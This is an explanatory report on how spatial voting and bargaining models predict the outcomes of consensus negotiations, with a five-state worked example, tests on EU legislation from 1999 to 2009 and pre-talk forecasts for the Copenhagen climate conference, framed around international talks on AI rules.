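# Can spatial voting models forecast consensus negotiations on AI?

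## How spatial models turn positions and a voting rule into a prediction

A spatial voting model represents each actor's preferred outcome mathematically, as a point on a scale, and assumes that the actor likes an outcome less the further it lies from that point. Given these positions and a rule for reaching decisions, the model predicts the outcome the actors will reach. Economists and political scientists first built such models for committees, elections and budget votes, and later applied them to the European Union and treaty talks.

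Governments now negotiate over artificial intelligence, on subjects from autonomous weapons to the testing of the most capable systems. Most of these talks proceed by consensus, meaning that the meeting adopts a text without a vote if no state formally objects. A government choosing a forum, or deciding how much effort to put into one, would like to know how strict a rule that forum can produce. Spatial models predict this as a number, but different models given the same positions can produce answers more than 40 points apart on a 100-point scale, so it helps to know how each model reaches its answer.

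### Five states on one scale

In a hypothetical example, five states negotiate on a scale from 0 (no international rule) to 100 (a strict rule with inspections). Their ideal points, the outcomes they like best, are 10, 40, 60, 70 and 90. The reversion point, the outcome if the talks fail, is 0. The state at 60 chairs the talks and is the proposer, meaning it writes the text that the others accept or reject.

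This set-up assumes that one scale captures the whole dispute, and that states know each other's positions and care only about their own results. It also assumes that each state judges an outcome only by its distance from the state's ideal point, so a rule ten points too strict is as bad as one ten points too lax. A state therefore prefers a text to failure whenever the text is closer to its ideal point than the reversion point is. If its ideal point is x and the reversion point is q, it prefers any text between q and 2x − q. With q at 0, the state at 10 will accept anything from 0 to 20, and the state at 40 anything from 0 to 80.

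Positions alone are not enough to predict a vote. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, lists what a forecaster must specify first: what the people who control the agenda want, what the voters want, the rules of the game, whether voters look ahead or simply react to the current proposal, and who knows what. Most of the disagreement between the models comes from the last three.

### Majority votes and the middle state

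The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the oldest result in 1948. Vlek sets out its assumptions in *Duncan Black*. A committee compares each motion with every other and adopts the one, if any, that beats all the rest by simple majority. Each member's preferences are single-peaked, meaning they fall away on both sides of one favourite point. Preferences based on distance from an ideal point are a special case. Under these conditions, the committee adopts the median member's favourite.

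The five states show why. In a vote between 60 and 50, the states at 60, 70 and 90 choose 60. In a vote between 60 and 65, the states at 10, 40 and 60 choose 60. At least three of the five states would vote against any move away from 60, so the median-voter prediction, the ideal point of the middle actor, is 60. The prediction would be the same if the state at 10 moved to 0 or the state at 90 moved to 100, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outer states are. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs applied the same reasoning to elections, where two parties competing for votes both move towards the median voter.

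Consensus talks do not work by simple majority, and requiring a larger majority makes change less likely. *The Elasticity of Committee Decisions with an Altering Size of Majority* (Black, 1987) uses the example of a club that charges a subscription of £1. Members are less likely to raise or lower the fee under a two-thirds rule than under a simple majority, and less likely still under unanimity. Black expected the same of countries meeting in a United Nations assembly, which would take fewer new decisions as the required majority grew.

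### Vetoes and the most reluctant state

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, built a general theory around veto players, the actors who must agree to any change. The theory was originally meant for comparing countries, since a president, a second chamber and a coalition partner can all be veto players. Ganghof (2003) reduces all such theories to the simple idea that an actor with a veto will use it against policies that harm its interests.

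The veto-player prediction is therefore a range. It contains every outcome that all veto players prefer to no agreement, and Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls this set the winset of the status quo. Under unanimity all five states are veto players. What they can agree on depends heavily on the reversion point:

| State's ideal point | Accepts if the reversion point is 0 | If it is 50 | If it is 100 |
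|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 100 |
| 40 | 0 to 80 | 30 to 50 | 0 to 100 |
| 60 | 0 to 100 | 50 to 70 | 20 to 100 |
| 70 | 0 to 100 | 50 to 90 | 40 to 100 |
| 90 | 0 to 100 | 50 to 100 | 80 to 100 |
| **All five** | **0 to 20** | **50 only** | **80 to 100** |

With no rule in place, the state at 10 refuses anything above 20, whatever the other four want. If the reversion point is anywhere from 10 to 90, such as 50, the state at 10 refuses anything stricter and the state at 90 refuses anything laxer, so nothing changes. If a very strict rule already exists, the state at 90 refuses anything below 80.

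Adding veto players never widens the range. A sixth state at 50 would leave the cap at 20, while a sixth state at 5 would lower it to 10. The cap moves two points for every point the most reluctant state moves. This helps diplomats who can persuade that state, but a forecaster who misjudges its position by five points will misjudge the cap by ten.

International relations scholars call a version of this idea the "law of the least ambitious program". Arild Underdal stated it in 1980 in a study of fisheries talks. When a measure needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they consider it only on its own merits, they can go no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz find that the law only partly overlaps with Tsebelis's theory. They read the law as predicting that the least ambitious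 state's position prevails, which is 10 in the example. Underdal's own wording allows anything that state will accept, up to 20.

The larger difference is what happens when negotiations fail. Underdal had new agreements in mind, where failure leaves each state to decide for itself. If a rule already exists and stays in force when negotiations fail, unanimity protects it, whether it is strict or lax. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990, which any permanent member could have prevented and, once they were in force, could keep in place. The last column of the table shows the same reversal.

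Underdal later narrowed the law to say that only a state the others cannot do without has a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. If the four stricter states in the example can sign a treaty among themselves, the most reluctant of them is the state at 40, which accepts anything up to 80. The four can then settle on 60, though their treaty will not bind the state at 10. If the treaty would be worthless without the state at 10, it again cannot go above 20. Forecasting any agreement on AI therefore depends in good part on deciding which states are indispensable.

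### The power of the proposer

Where the talks will end within the range from 0 to 20 depends on who writes the text. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed American referendums on local budgets, in which a school board or agency proposes a sum and voters can only accept or reject it. They assumed that the proposer wants to spend as much as possible. Voters cannot hold out for the median voter's preferred sum, since nobody else may propose it.

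In the five-state example, the proposer at 60 picks the acceptable text closest to its own position. Under unanimity, that text is at 20. If the state at 10 were the proposer, it would propose 10 and the others would accept. If four of the five votes are enough, the proposer at 60 no longer needs the state at 10. The states at 40, 60, 70 and 90 all prefer 60 to no agreement, so the prediction is 60. Under the same rule, a proposer at 90 would propose 80, the highest position the state at 40 would accept.

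Romer and Rosenthal showed that a proposer gains more when the reversion point, the outcome if the proposal fails, is worse for the voters. Suppose that three votes out of five decide and the chair, who makes the proposal, is at 90. If the reversion point is 0, the chair gets 90. If it is 45, the state at 60, whose vote the chair needs, accepts nothing above 75, so the chair has to settle for 75. If it is 60, that state rejects any change and the chair gains nothing.

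In Oregon, state law let school districts levy a certain sum without asking voters. Because that sum depended on what the district had spent in 1916, the fall-back varied between districts for reasons that had little to do with present needs. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, examines a later change in the law. Before 1987 the fall-back was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose budget was rejected could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before, and this "safety net" sharply limited school boards' ability to frighten voters into approving large budgets. The finding supports the mechanism, though Oregon voters could not amend the proposal. Conference delegates can, so a chair who presents a text as "take it or leave it" may find that they amend it instead.

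When states consider several texts, the order also matters. Hovi and Sprinz work through a case that fits the example. Suppose the five states consider one text at 12 and another at 18, both of which every state prefers to failure. If 18 comes first, the state at 10 vetoes it, knowing that the others will then accept 12 rather than no agreement. If 12 comes first, the state at 90 vetoes it, knowing that the state at 10 would still prefer 18 to 0. Either way the last text wins, even though the states' positions and the voting rule are the same.

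### Bargaining and the weighted mean

Negotiators do not usually see themselves as voting on a chair's text. They trade concessions, and bargaining models treat the result as a division of the gains from agreement. The standard model comes from the mathematician John Nash. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, write it for any number of actors. Let u stand for an actor's satisfaction, O for the outcome and Q for the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the O that makes this product as large as possible:

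(u₁(O) − u₁(Q)) × (u₂(O) − u₂(Q)) × … × (uₙ(O) − uₙ(Q))

Each bracket holds one actor's gain over failure. Because the formula multiplies these gains, an outcome that gives any actor almost no gain gets a low score. To allow for unequal power, the modeller raises each bracket to an exponent that reflects the actor's resources.

With a reversion point of 0, a text O between 10 and 20 gives the state at 10 a gain of 20 − O and each of the other four a gain of O. The product of these gains is O⁴ × (20 − O), which peaks at O = 16. So the exact Nash solution lies within the range that the veto-player model allows, below the 20 that a chair could extract.

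Most forecasters use a simpler formula, the weighted-mean prediction, also known as the compromise model. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, gives it as

O = (p₁s₁x₁ + p₂s₂x₂ + … + pₙsₙxₙ) / (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ)

where x is an actor's ideal point, p its power and s its salience, meaning how much it cares about this issue compared with others. With equal weights the five states average 54. If the state at 10 has five times the weight of each other state, the sum is 50 + 40 + 60 + 70 + 90 = 310, the weights add up to 9, and the prediction drops to 34. That state may be five times as powerful, or merely care five times as much. The formula treats the two alike.

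The weighted mean is a first-order approximation of the Nash solution if each actor's loss grows with the square of the distance between its position and the outcome, a result that Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, in *Evidence with insight*, credit to Christopher Achen. With each squared distance multiplied by the actor's salience, the Nash solution maximizes the product of the actors' gains over failure, each raised to the actor's power. At the maximum, the terms pᵢsᵢ(xᵢ − O)/gᵢ add up to zero, where pᵢ is actor i's power, sᵢ its salience, xᵢ its position, gᵢ its gain over failure, and O the outcome. If the gains are all about the same size, they cancel, and solving for O gives the weighted mean.

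When every actor regards a breakdown as far worse than any text under discussion, they all gain about the same amount from an agreement. If failure hurts each of the five states as much as a rule 100 points from its ideal, the exact Nash solution is about 53, a point below the plain mean. If the reversion point is back at 0, where the state at 10 hardly minds failure, the solution with squared losses falls to about 16. The gap between the weighted mean and the veto-player range thus depends largely on how much the most reluctant state would suffer if the talks collapsed. Even specialists set the disagreement point by assumption. Schneider, Finke and Bailer set it at the satisfaction an actor could expect from pure chance.

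Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén observe that European Union officials regard unanimous decisions as the proper way to legislate, even when a majority could outvote the others. Governments that meet repeatedly make concessions now because they expect others to do the same later, and states that rarely meet have less reason to concede.

Power is the weakest input. A common measure in European studies is the Shapley-Shubik index, the share of all possible coalitions in which an actor casts the decisive vote. Golub notes that under unanimity everyone's vote is decisive, so all members score the same. In consensus talks, the formal rule therefore justifies only equal weights. A forecaster who gives a great power five times the weight of a small state is using judgement, and judgements vary. When researchers asked 18 practitioners to rate the relative power of the European Commission under one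 legislative procedure, the answers ranged from 10 to 100.

The weighted mean also rewards exaggeration because it doesn't penalize extreme positions. If the state at 10 with its fivefold weight claims to want 0, the prediction falls from 34 to 29. Under unanimity, a bluff can work even better. If the state at 10 convinced the others that its ideal point was 5, it would appear to reject anything above 10, and the chair would offer it exactly what it wanted. Forecasts based on the positions governments announce are distorted by these bluffs.

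### More than one issue

Real agreements rarely cover only one issue, and adding a second changes the results of every model. Suppose the five states also negotiate over money to help poorer states comply, on a second scale from 0 to 100 with a reversion point of 0. The state at 10 on strictness wants 90 on money and cares about money twice as much as about strictness. The others want 20 on money and weigh the two issues equally. When each state's losses on both issues are added up, all five prefer a package of 60 on strictness and 50 on money to failure, whereas unanimity limited them to 20 when they negotiated over strictness alone.

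Koenig and Proksch (2006) modelled a trade of this kind for a European directive on honey. In their calculation, every member state gained from the trade, and the predicted bargain was close to the actual law. A single directive isn't enough to establish a general pattern, and trades may also hurt states outside them. Some forecasting programs, including the Exchange Model, compute trades explicitly. This report covers that model's forecasts for climate conferences later.

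Majority voting may produce no stable outcome. If three states sit at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 units, a text in the centre lies 58 units from each. Two states prefer the midpoint of the side between them, which is 50 units from both. But the state left out can then offer one of those two a text that lies 40 units from it and 60 from itself, which both prefer to the midpoint. The state now left out can make a similar offer, and the cycle can continue without end. Tsebelis predicts a winset instead of a point because of this instability. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, show that requiring a larger majority can restore stability. Under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, no proposal can beat the average voter's ideal point if it needs 64 percent of the votes.

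Instability lets whoever sets the agenda steer the outcome. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a proposer who can make one proposal after another obtains their favourite outcome from any starting point, provided that the range of possible policies is rich enough. This holds even though voters look ahead and the proposer cannot commit to future proposals. A state with a veto can stop such a sequence by refusing every step that leaves it worse off than the reversion point.

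Consensus talks have the opposite problem of too many stable outcomes. Every text inside the triangle is stable under unanimity, because any change would move the text further from at least one state's ideal point. A theory that permits so many outcomes is hard to refute and gives negotiators little guidance.

### How consensus differs from unanimity in law

Consensus and unanimity are different rules in law, though models usually treat them as the same. Under unanimity every member must agree, normally by voting in favour, although in the European Union's Council a unanimous act can pass when a member abstains. Under consensus there is no vote. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. Under the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization, only objections from members present at the meeting when the decision is made count,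 so a member that is silent or absent does not block it.

States also use consensus more often than formal rules require it. Hovi and Sprinz reproduce figures from a database of international environmental regimes, in which unanimity and consensus together make up 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of the rules that states follow in practice. Consensus alone makes up 20 percent of the formal rules and 58 percent of those followed in practice.

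Under consensus, a state can block a text only if it is willing to object in front of the others. If the state at 10 dislikes objecting publicly as much as it dislikes ten points of distance, it will accept a text at 30 instead of 20. Some treaties also allow a vote as a last resort. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, lets three quarters of the parties present and voting adopt an amendment once efforts at consensus have failed. If four of the five states could do the same, the state at 10 would let a draft at 55 pass, because a vote would produce 60. Finally, a state can let a treaty text through and then decline to ratify it, so it has less reason to object.

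Political scientists call the effect of a possible vote the "shadow of the vote". Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* tested common beliefs about it on 1,262 proposals for European directives from 1974 to 1995. The median time from proposal to adoption fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, although most scholars had assumed that an informal right of veto paralysed the ministers in the 1970s. These figures measure speed, so they don't show whether the threat of a vote changed the content of the laws.

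### How to score a forecast

A fair test needs positions recorded before the outcome, and those are hard to find. Hörl, Warntjen and Wonka, in *Built on quicksand*, reviewed a decade of spatial models of European lawmaking and found scholars reaching incompatible conclusions with the same method. Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett placed the actors on a scale from less to more integration and concluded that a new legislative procedure had left the European Parliament worse off. Christophe Crombez used an economic left-right scale and concluded that the Parliament had gained. Their conclusions depended largely on the choice of scale. Positions, reversion points and outcomes are also all difficult to measure.

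For outcomes on a scale, the usual score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual outcomes in points. If the five states end up at 25, the veto-player prediction of 20 is off by 5 points, the weighted mean of 34 by 9, the plain mean of 54 by 29 and the median of 60 by 35. If a second negotiation with the same line-up ends at 55, the average error over both cases is 20 points for the veto-player prediction and the median, and 15 for both means, so the ranking from the first case no longer holds.

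An error of 15 points is hard to interpret without knowing how well a forecaster could do with no theory. Golub adopts Achen's principle that a model should beat a very simple baseline, such as the plain mean of all positions. The weighted mean has struggled to do this on European Union laws. Deadlock is common in consensus talks, so a forecast of no change is often harder to beat than the plain mean.

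Forecasters use the Brier score to grade predictions on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a conference will adopt anything at all. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If one conference in five succeeds, someone who always answers 20 percent averages 0.16, and a model is useful only if it scores lower than that.

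Spatial models do not produce probabilities on their own. The veto-player model predicts either agreement or deadlock, and a wrong prediction made with certainty scores 1, the worst possible score. A forecaster can get a probability from the model by assigning probabilities to its inputs. For example, if the forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that the most reluctant state really wants no rule at all, and so has an ideal point of 0 and will accept nothing, the model gives a 70 percent chance of agreement. The weighted mean cannot give a probability of agreement this way because it always predicts a text.

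## European Union laws, 1999 to 2009: the largest test of the models

The European Union adopts hundreds of laws a year, and political scientists have scored the models on many of the disputes behind them. Arms control produces a treaty only every few years, so a forecaster who gets three of them right may be lucky. An early trial on a few EU decisions gave a misleading result for the same reason. The challenge model, in which actors give way under each other's threats, did as well as the weighted mean or slightly better. On a larger set it did much worse, and Schneider and colleagues attributed the earlier result to "statistical good fortune".

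### How the researchers recorded positions

The data come from the Decision-making in the European Union project. Its first round covered 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals, from the years when the Union had 15 members. Thomson's *Resolving controversy in the European Union* tests the models on an expanded set of 331 issues from 125 proposals. The proposals date from 1999 to 2009, before and after ten countries joined in 2004.

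For each proposal, researchers interviewed people who knew the negotiation well, many of them participants. The informants identified the disputed issues and, on each one, placed the actors with the most extreme positions at 0 and 100. They placed the other governments, the European Commission (which drafts the laws) and the European Parliament in between. They also estimated how much each actor cared about each issue, and marked the outcome and the reversion point on the same scale. An error of 20 points is therefore a fifth of the distance between the actors who disagreed most.

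The scales are coarse. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, notes that three quarters of the 162 outcomes are multiples of ten. The data also lack a reversion point for 37 issues, which is a serious gap for any model that depends on one.

Governments vote on EU laws in the Council of Ministers. Some laws in the first round of data needed unanimity, and others needed a qualified majority of 62 out of 87 votes. The four largest countries had ten votes each and Luxembourg had two. The Council could ignore the Parliament's opinion under the consultation procedure but needed the Parliament's agreement under codecision.

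### How far off the forecasts were

Golub calculated the weighted mean's errors on the 162 issues, taking each actor's power from the voting rules. He then used a program to search for power scores that fitted the outcomes better, first allowing any value from 0 to 100 and then only values within the range experts had suggested for each actor.

| Procedure | Issues | Error with power from voting rules | Error with best power scores in experts' range | Error with best power scores of any size |
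|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority, consultation | 55 | 23.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Qualified majority, codecision | 56 | 27.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| Unanimity, consultation | 39 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 10.8 |
| Unanimity, codecision | 12 | 19.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 |

When actors' power is calculated from the voting rules, the average error is about 25 points under qualified majority and 18 under unanimity. The voting rule may not explain the gap, because the laws also differed in subject. Under the consultation procedure, most of the issues decided by unanimity concerned justice and home affairs, while those decided by majority were mainly about agriculture.

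These are large errors, and Christopher Achen found that the plain mean of all positions did just as well, so the information about power did not improve the forecasts. Part of the reason, according to other studies, is that states with more votes in the Council do not get outcomes closer to their wishes than states with fewer. In head-to-head comparisons, Finland did better than France, Germany and Italy.

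Golub searched for the power scores of 17 actors that best fit the outcomes. Testing every combination of 41 possible scores per actor would have taken the fastest supercomputer nearly 100,000 years, so he used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best guesses. The errors fell, but the best scores are hard to believe. They gave France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom no power under codecision with majority voting. They made Sweden very powerful under majority voting and almost powerless under unanimity. With 17 adjustable scores and only 12 issues in the smallest group, a close fit proves little. Even scores chosen to fit the known outcomes left an error of about 20 points under qualified majority, so poor measures of power cannot be the model's only problem.

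The median picks out a single position, so it is often either exactly right or far off. On nine further EU issues, Bueno de Mesquita found an average error of 29.4 points for the median and 11.8 for the weighted mean. But on the 37 issues without a reversion point, the median's typical error was the lowest of all the models he compared. His own new model had an average error of 8.9 points on the nine issues. It needed an extra estimate of each actor's resolve, meaning its willingness to hold out rather than settle. When he gave every actor the same resolve, the error rose to about 22.

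### Why models that ignore the rules did better

Procedural models follow the legal rules on who proposes, who can amend and how many votes a text needs. Bargaining models, such as the weighted mean and the Nash solution, assume that the actors reach the real agreement before anyone votes. In the tests that Schneider and colleagues summarize, bargaining models beat procedural ones, and models that combined the two did worse the more of the procedure they included.

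A procedural model treats each law as a single game in which a government takes whatever the rules allow. In such a model, a proposer with a qualified majority would leave the minority with nothing. EU governments rarely behave like that because they usually seek unanimity. In 2004, when Cyprus was resisting a settlement on opening membership talks with Turkey, the French president, Jacques Chirac, reportedly told its leader, "This is not the way we do business in the EU."

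Changing alliances help to sustain this habit. A single scale accounts for only about a third of the variation in governments' positions across the issues, so opponents on one issue may be allies on the next. A fixed majority would have little reason to make concessions, but governments that expect to need each other usually settle on a text that gives everyone something, which is roughly what an average of their positions predicts.

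The exchange model, which allows two actors to swap concessions on two issues, did no better than the weighted mean on these data. The swaps it predicted would have done other governments about twice as much harm as good, giving those that lost a reason to obstruct them.

### The dispute over measurement error

The ranking of the models might also reflect bad data. Slapin tested this in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* with invented negotiations whose outcomes followed a procedural model. Two actors bargained over 150 issues, with the reversion point always at 0. A reluctant actor, representing the Council, had ideal points between 0 and 60. The other, representing the Commission or the Parliament, had ideal points between 40 and 100 and made a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. The outcome was therefore twice the reluctant actor's ideal point, or the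 proposer's ideal point if that was lower.

Slapin then added random error to every position and outcome, to simulate imperfect interviews, and checked whether the procedural model or the Nash solution seemed to explain the results better. When the error had a standard deviation of 2 points, the analysis always identified the right model. At 4 points it did so in 77 percent of simulations, and at 8 points in fewer than 2 percent.

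The reason is that averaging cancels measurement errors, while the procedural formula magnifies them. Suppose the reluctant actor is really at 20 and the proposer at 80, but an interviewer records the reluctant actor at 28. The procedural prediction rises from 40 to 56, while the mean of the two positions rises only from 50 to 54. Slapin concluded that researchers could not use the EU data to tell the models apart. He also concluded that measurement error made the Parliament and the Commission look weaker than they are, because the Council's position is measured as an average over many governments and the other two positions as single points. When he corrected for this in the real data, the estimated influence of the Parliament and the Commission roughly doubled.

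Errors of this size are plausible. *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?* (König and Junge, 2009) describes a check in which a second group of experts, mostly from the Parliament, estimated the positions of actors and outcomes on seven laws. Of the 31 estimates that researchers could compare with the first group's, 15 differed by 5 points or less, 13 by 6 to 25, and three by 50 or more.

Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014), in *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, accepted that measurement error matters but argued that the result of Slapin's simulations depends on an unrealistic assumption about how preferences are spread among EU decision makers. They simulated data that more closely resembled the positions in existing evidence. In these simulations, when the procedural model was true, it made the most accurate predictions, even with large amounts of measurement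 error. If they are right, the bargaining models really do predict better. Leinaweaver and Thomson still advised against discarding procedural models.

### When failure is expensive

A later test suggests that the procedural models had a different fault, the wrong reversion point. It covers 35 disputed issues from reforms of the EU's rules on national debts and deficits between 1997 and 2013. Failure to agree would have done serious harm throughout this period. In 1997 it would probably have kept some countries out of the euro, and during the debt crisis it would have delayed bailouts and risked breaking up the currency.

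The researchers set the existing provision at 0, or the most conservative position if there was no existing provision. They ran two versions of the procedural model and two of the Nash solution. In one version, a government compares a proposed clause with the existing one and rejects it if it prefers the old text. In the other, failing to agree is so bad that this comparison no longer limits the deal. The Commission can then choose its favourite among the texts that the governments, and the Parliament where it has a say, would not jointly want to change.

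| Model | Mean absolute error on the 35 issues |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 18.5 |
| Procedural, failure very costly | 20.0 |
| Plain mean | 20.3 |
| Nash solution, failure very costly | 20.7 |
| Procedural, existing clause as reversion point | 31.4 |
| Nash solution, existing clause as reversion point | 47.9 |
| No change at all | 59.3 |

Changing this one assumption cut the procedural model's error by 11 points and the Nash solution's by 27. With the existing clause as the fall-back, both models predicted small reforms, averaging between 31 and 34 on the scale, while the actual average was 59. A finance minister who rejected one clause could put the whole package at risk, so the choice was not between that clause and the old one.

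The procedural model with costly failure was closer than the weighted mean on 18 issues, further away on 11 and tied on six. Its misses were larger, so its average is slightly worse.

Scoring such cases takes legal judgement. In 1997 Germany and the Netherlands wanted to excuse a country from the deficit limit automatically only if its economy shrank by at least 2 percent in a year. Belgium, France and Italy wanted the Council to decide. The regulation included the 2 percent figure, but another paragraph let the Council excuse milder recessions. The researchers scored the outcome at 50, though a quick reader would score it as a win for Germany.

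They also tested how much such coding errors matter. Randomly reclassifying positions shifted the procedural models' errors by 5.5 points on average and the bargaining models' by 1.1. They then assumed that the procedural model with costly failure was true and reclassified positions again, and its error was still 10.3 points. So Slapin is right that noise hurts procedural models more. But this model's predictions differed from the weighted mean's by 18.6 points on average. If the procedural model had been true, the weighted mean would have missed by about that much and done worse than the procedural model, as Leinaweaver and Thomson would expect.

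The costly-failure result has limits. The researchers chose reforms where collapse would have been painful. Daniel Finke and Stefanie Bailer studied the most recent of these reforms, using fewer and broader issues, and found that a procedural model with an ordinary reversion point did best. The Nash solution with the existing clause as fall-back was the worst model overall but the most accurate on laws that needed unanimity. That fits the theory, since a government with a veto can hold out for the old text, but there were few such laws.

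### Why governments vote for texts they dislike

If a government prefers the existing law to a proposal, a spatial model predicts that it will vote no. König and Junge compared this prediction with the Council's minutes for 48 proposals whose reversion point was known. The model predicted that about a quarter of the votes would be rejections, but governments voted no only 14 times out of 719, always on laws that could pass without them. Where the law required unanimity, the model predicted 47 rejections, each enough to block a proposal, but no government voted no.

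The Commission makes consensus easier by choosing what to propose. Across all 66 proposals, excluding missing data, governments wanted more integration than existing law provided in 64 percent of cases, no change in 28 percent and less integration in only 8 percent, so few wanted to move in the opposite direction. To explain why governments that preferred no change gave way, König and Junge looked to trades across laws.

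The Council's structure makes such trades easy. Working groups of officials settle most details of a proposal. Ambassadors, who handle many subjects, deal with what remains and can link laws under discussion in the same period. Ministers then meet by subject and can link laws in their own field. To see whether this could produce consensus, König and Junge drew random bundles of up to ten proposals, either from one policy field or from one year, and calculated whether each government would prefer the whole bundle to no change. Predicted support rose quickly after a few links. Support stayed flat when they repeated the exercise with random positions, so adding more issues does not alone explain the rise.

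This shows that trades could explain the missing vetoes, though the minutes don't record whether governments made such trades. It also helps to explain the exchange model's disappointing results, because that model allowed swaps only between issues in the same proposal. More direct evidence that positions change comes from *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors’ Policy Positions*. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) recorded each actor's position on 28 proposals twice, soon after the Commission published its draft and again just before adoption. Positions often changed, so a government's opening position is a poor guide to its vote. Compromise and exchange explained the changes best.

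### From 15 governments to 128

A conference of 128 states lacks much of what makes averages work in Brussels. States that meet on one subject for a few weeks a year have little to trade and few chances to repay a favour. Private understandings are also harder to reach in a larger group, since 15 governments form 105 pairs, 25 form 300, and 128 form 8,128. Schneider and colleagues expected shared norms to weaken as the Union grew, but König and Junge report that the Council went on adopting more than 90 percent of Commission proposals after several enlargements. The habit of consensus survived the growth in membership, at least while governments continued to deal with each other constantly.

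The EU figures also exclude proposals that never reached a decision because the Commission withdrew them or the governments shelved them. The errors of 18 to 25 points therefore measure how accurately the models predict the terms of a deal, not how often talks collapse. At a conference where deadlock is common, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of agreement separately.

The closest EU equivalent to a consensus conference is the group of 51 issues decided by unanimity, where every government had a veto. The weighted mean still came within about 18 points of the outcome. But those governments had to negotiate with each other again the following week, usually over a law they wanted. A state that would be content with no arms treaty gives up little by blocking one, so if a treaty needs such a state, the veto-player range is the safer starting point.

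For the EU laws, the weighted and unweighted means of the negotiators' positions were closest to the outcomes. Most procedural models were far off, as was the Nash solution when it assumed that the negotiators would lose little by failing to agree. Researchers made all these predictions after the laws had been decided.

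## Copenhagen 2009 and Paris 2015: forecasts published before the talks

The UN climate conferences in Copenhagen (December 2009) and Paris (December 2015) are a stricter test because modellers published their forecasts before the talks. Almost every government attends these conferences, which adopt decisions by consensus.

### Copenhagen, December 2009

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions through 2012 but set no limits for developing countries. As *Copenhagen and the Consequences* recounts, the Copenhagen conference was meant to produce a legally binding treaty for 2013 to 2020. The reversion point, meaning the outcome if the talks failed, was that the Kyoto targets would expire with nothing to replace them.

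The sociologist Frans Stokman published a forecast, *Kopenhagen klimaatverdrag niet meer haalbaar?* ("Copenhagen climate treaty no longer feasible?"), nine days before the conference opened. Stokman (2009) relied on interviews with two experts at the Stockholm Environment Institute, who named seven disputed issues and estimated the positions, salience and influence of eleven countries or groups of countries. One of the most disputed issues was the form of the deal, measured on a scale where 0 meant only decisions and pledges, 50 a new treaty, and 100 an extension of Kyoto. The experts placed the United States and Canada near 0, the European Union and Japan at 50, and China, India and most developing countries at 100.

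The weighted mean on this issue was 61, and simulated trades between countries lowered it to 57. Stokman doubted that governments would agree on either result. He scored agreement on each issue as 100 minus the standard deviation of the positions, weighted by influence, and treated scores below 80 as a warning. Before the trades, all seven issues scored between 59 and 74. Afterward, five scored 80 or more, but the form of the deal stayed at 61, and the obligations of fast-growing economies such as China and India at 64. The experts rated the United States' desire for consensus at 10 out of 100, compared with 90 for the EU. Stokman predicted no overall agreement unless the American, Chinese and Indian contributions became voluntary.

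Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose model appeared in the tests on EU laws, was more pessimistic. Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009) reported in August that he expected the talks to fail, and he repeated the forecast in *Foreign Policy* in October. ABC7 News' *Hoover scholar predicts U.N. climate conference failure* quotes his prediction as "A feel-good agreement. No teeth." According to Scientific American's *Game Theory*, his simulation also predicted that rich countries would tighten their emission rules for 30 to 40 years, and that the political will for tougher rules would almost disappear by the end of the century.

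The Copenhagen conference produced no treaty. The United States, China, Brazil, India and South Africa drafted a political text, the Copenhagen Accord, which most other countries accepted reluctantly (Carnegie Endowment, 2009). The Accord let countries state their commitments in their own terms. Rich countries promised percentage cuts from different base years, while China and India promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output (Brookings, *Comparing Climate Commitments*).

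On Stokman's scale for the form of the deal, that result is close to 0. His report did not apply the median-voter or veto-player models, but its data can be used to test them after the event. The median of the eleven groups is Russia, at about 90. The United States was at 10 or 20. With a reversion point of 0, it would have accepted nothing above 40, which rules out a new treaty at 50.

By then, failure was easy to forecast. In August, Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations had called the odds of a comprehensive treaty "vanishingly small", as quoted in Grist's *Lower expectations for Copenhagen, says Foreign Affairs journal* (2009). On 1 October, Chatham House's *Climate Change Talks* (2009) predicted either outright failure or a broad political agreement with little substance. Neither forecast used a model. Stokman wrote that it was already clear that governments would sign no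 treaty in Copenhagen, and that the open question was whether they would settle the main issues. Both modellers correctly predicted before the talks that there would be no comprehensive agreement. The veto-player prediction, calculated afterwards, also fits the result, but the weighted mean and the median wrongly pointed to a treaty.

### How the Exchange Model works

Stokman's Exchange Model represents negotiation as trade. It starts from the weighted mean on each issue and assumes everyone expects that result if nobody trades. The program then looks for two actors who are on opposite sides of the expected result on two issues and differ on which issue matters more to them. Each gives way on the issue it cares about less.

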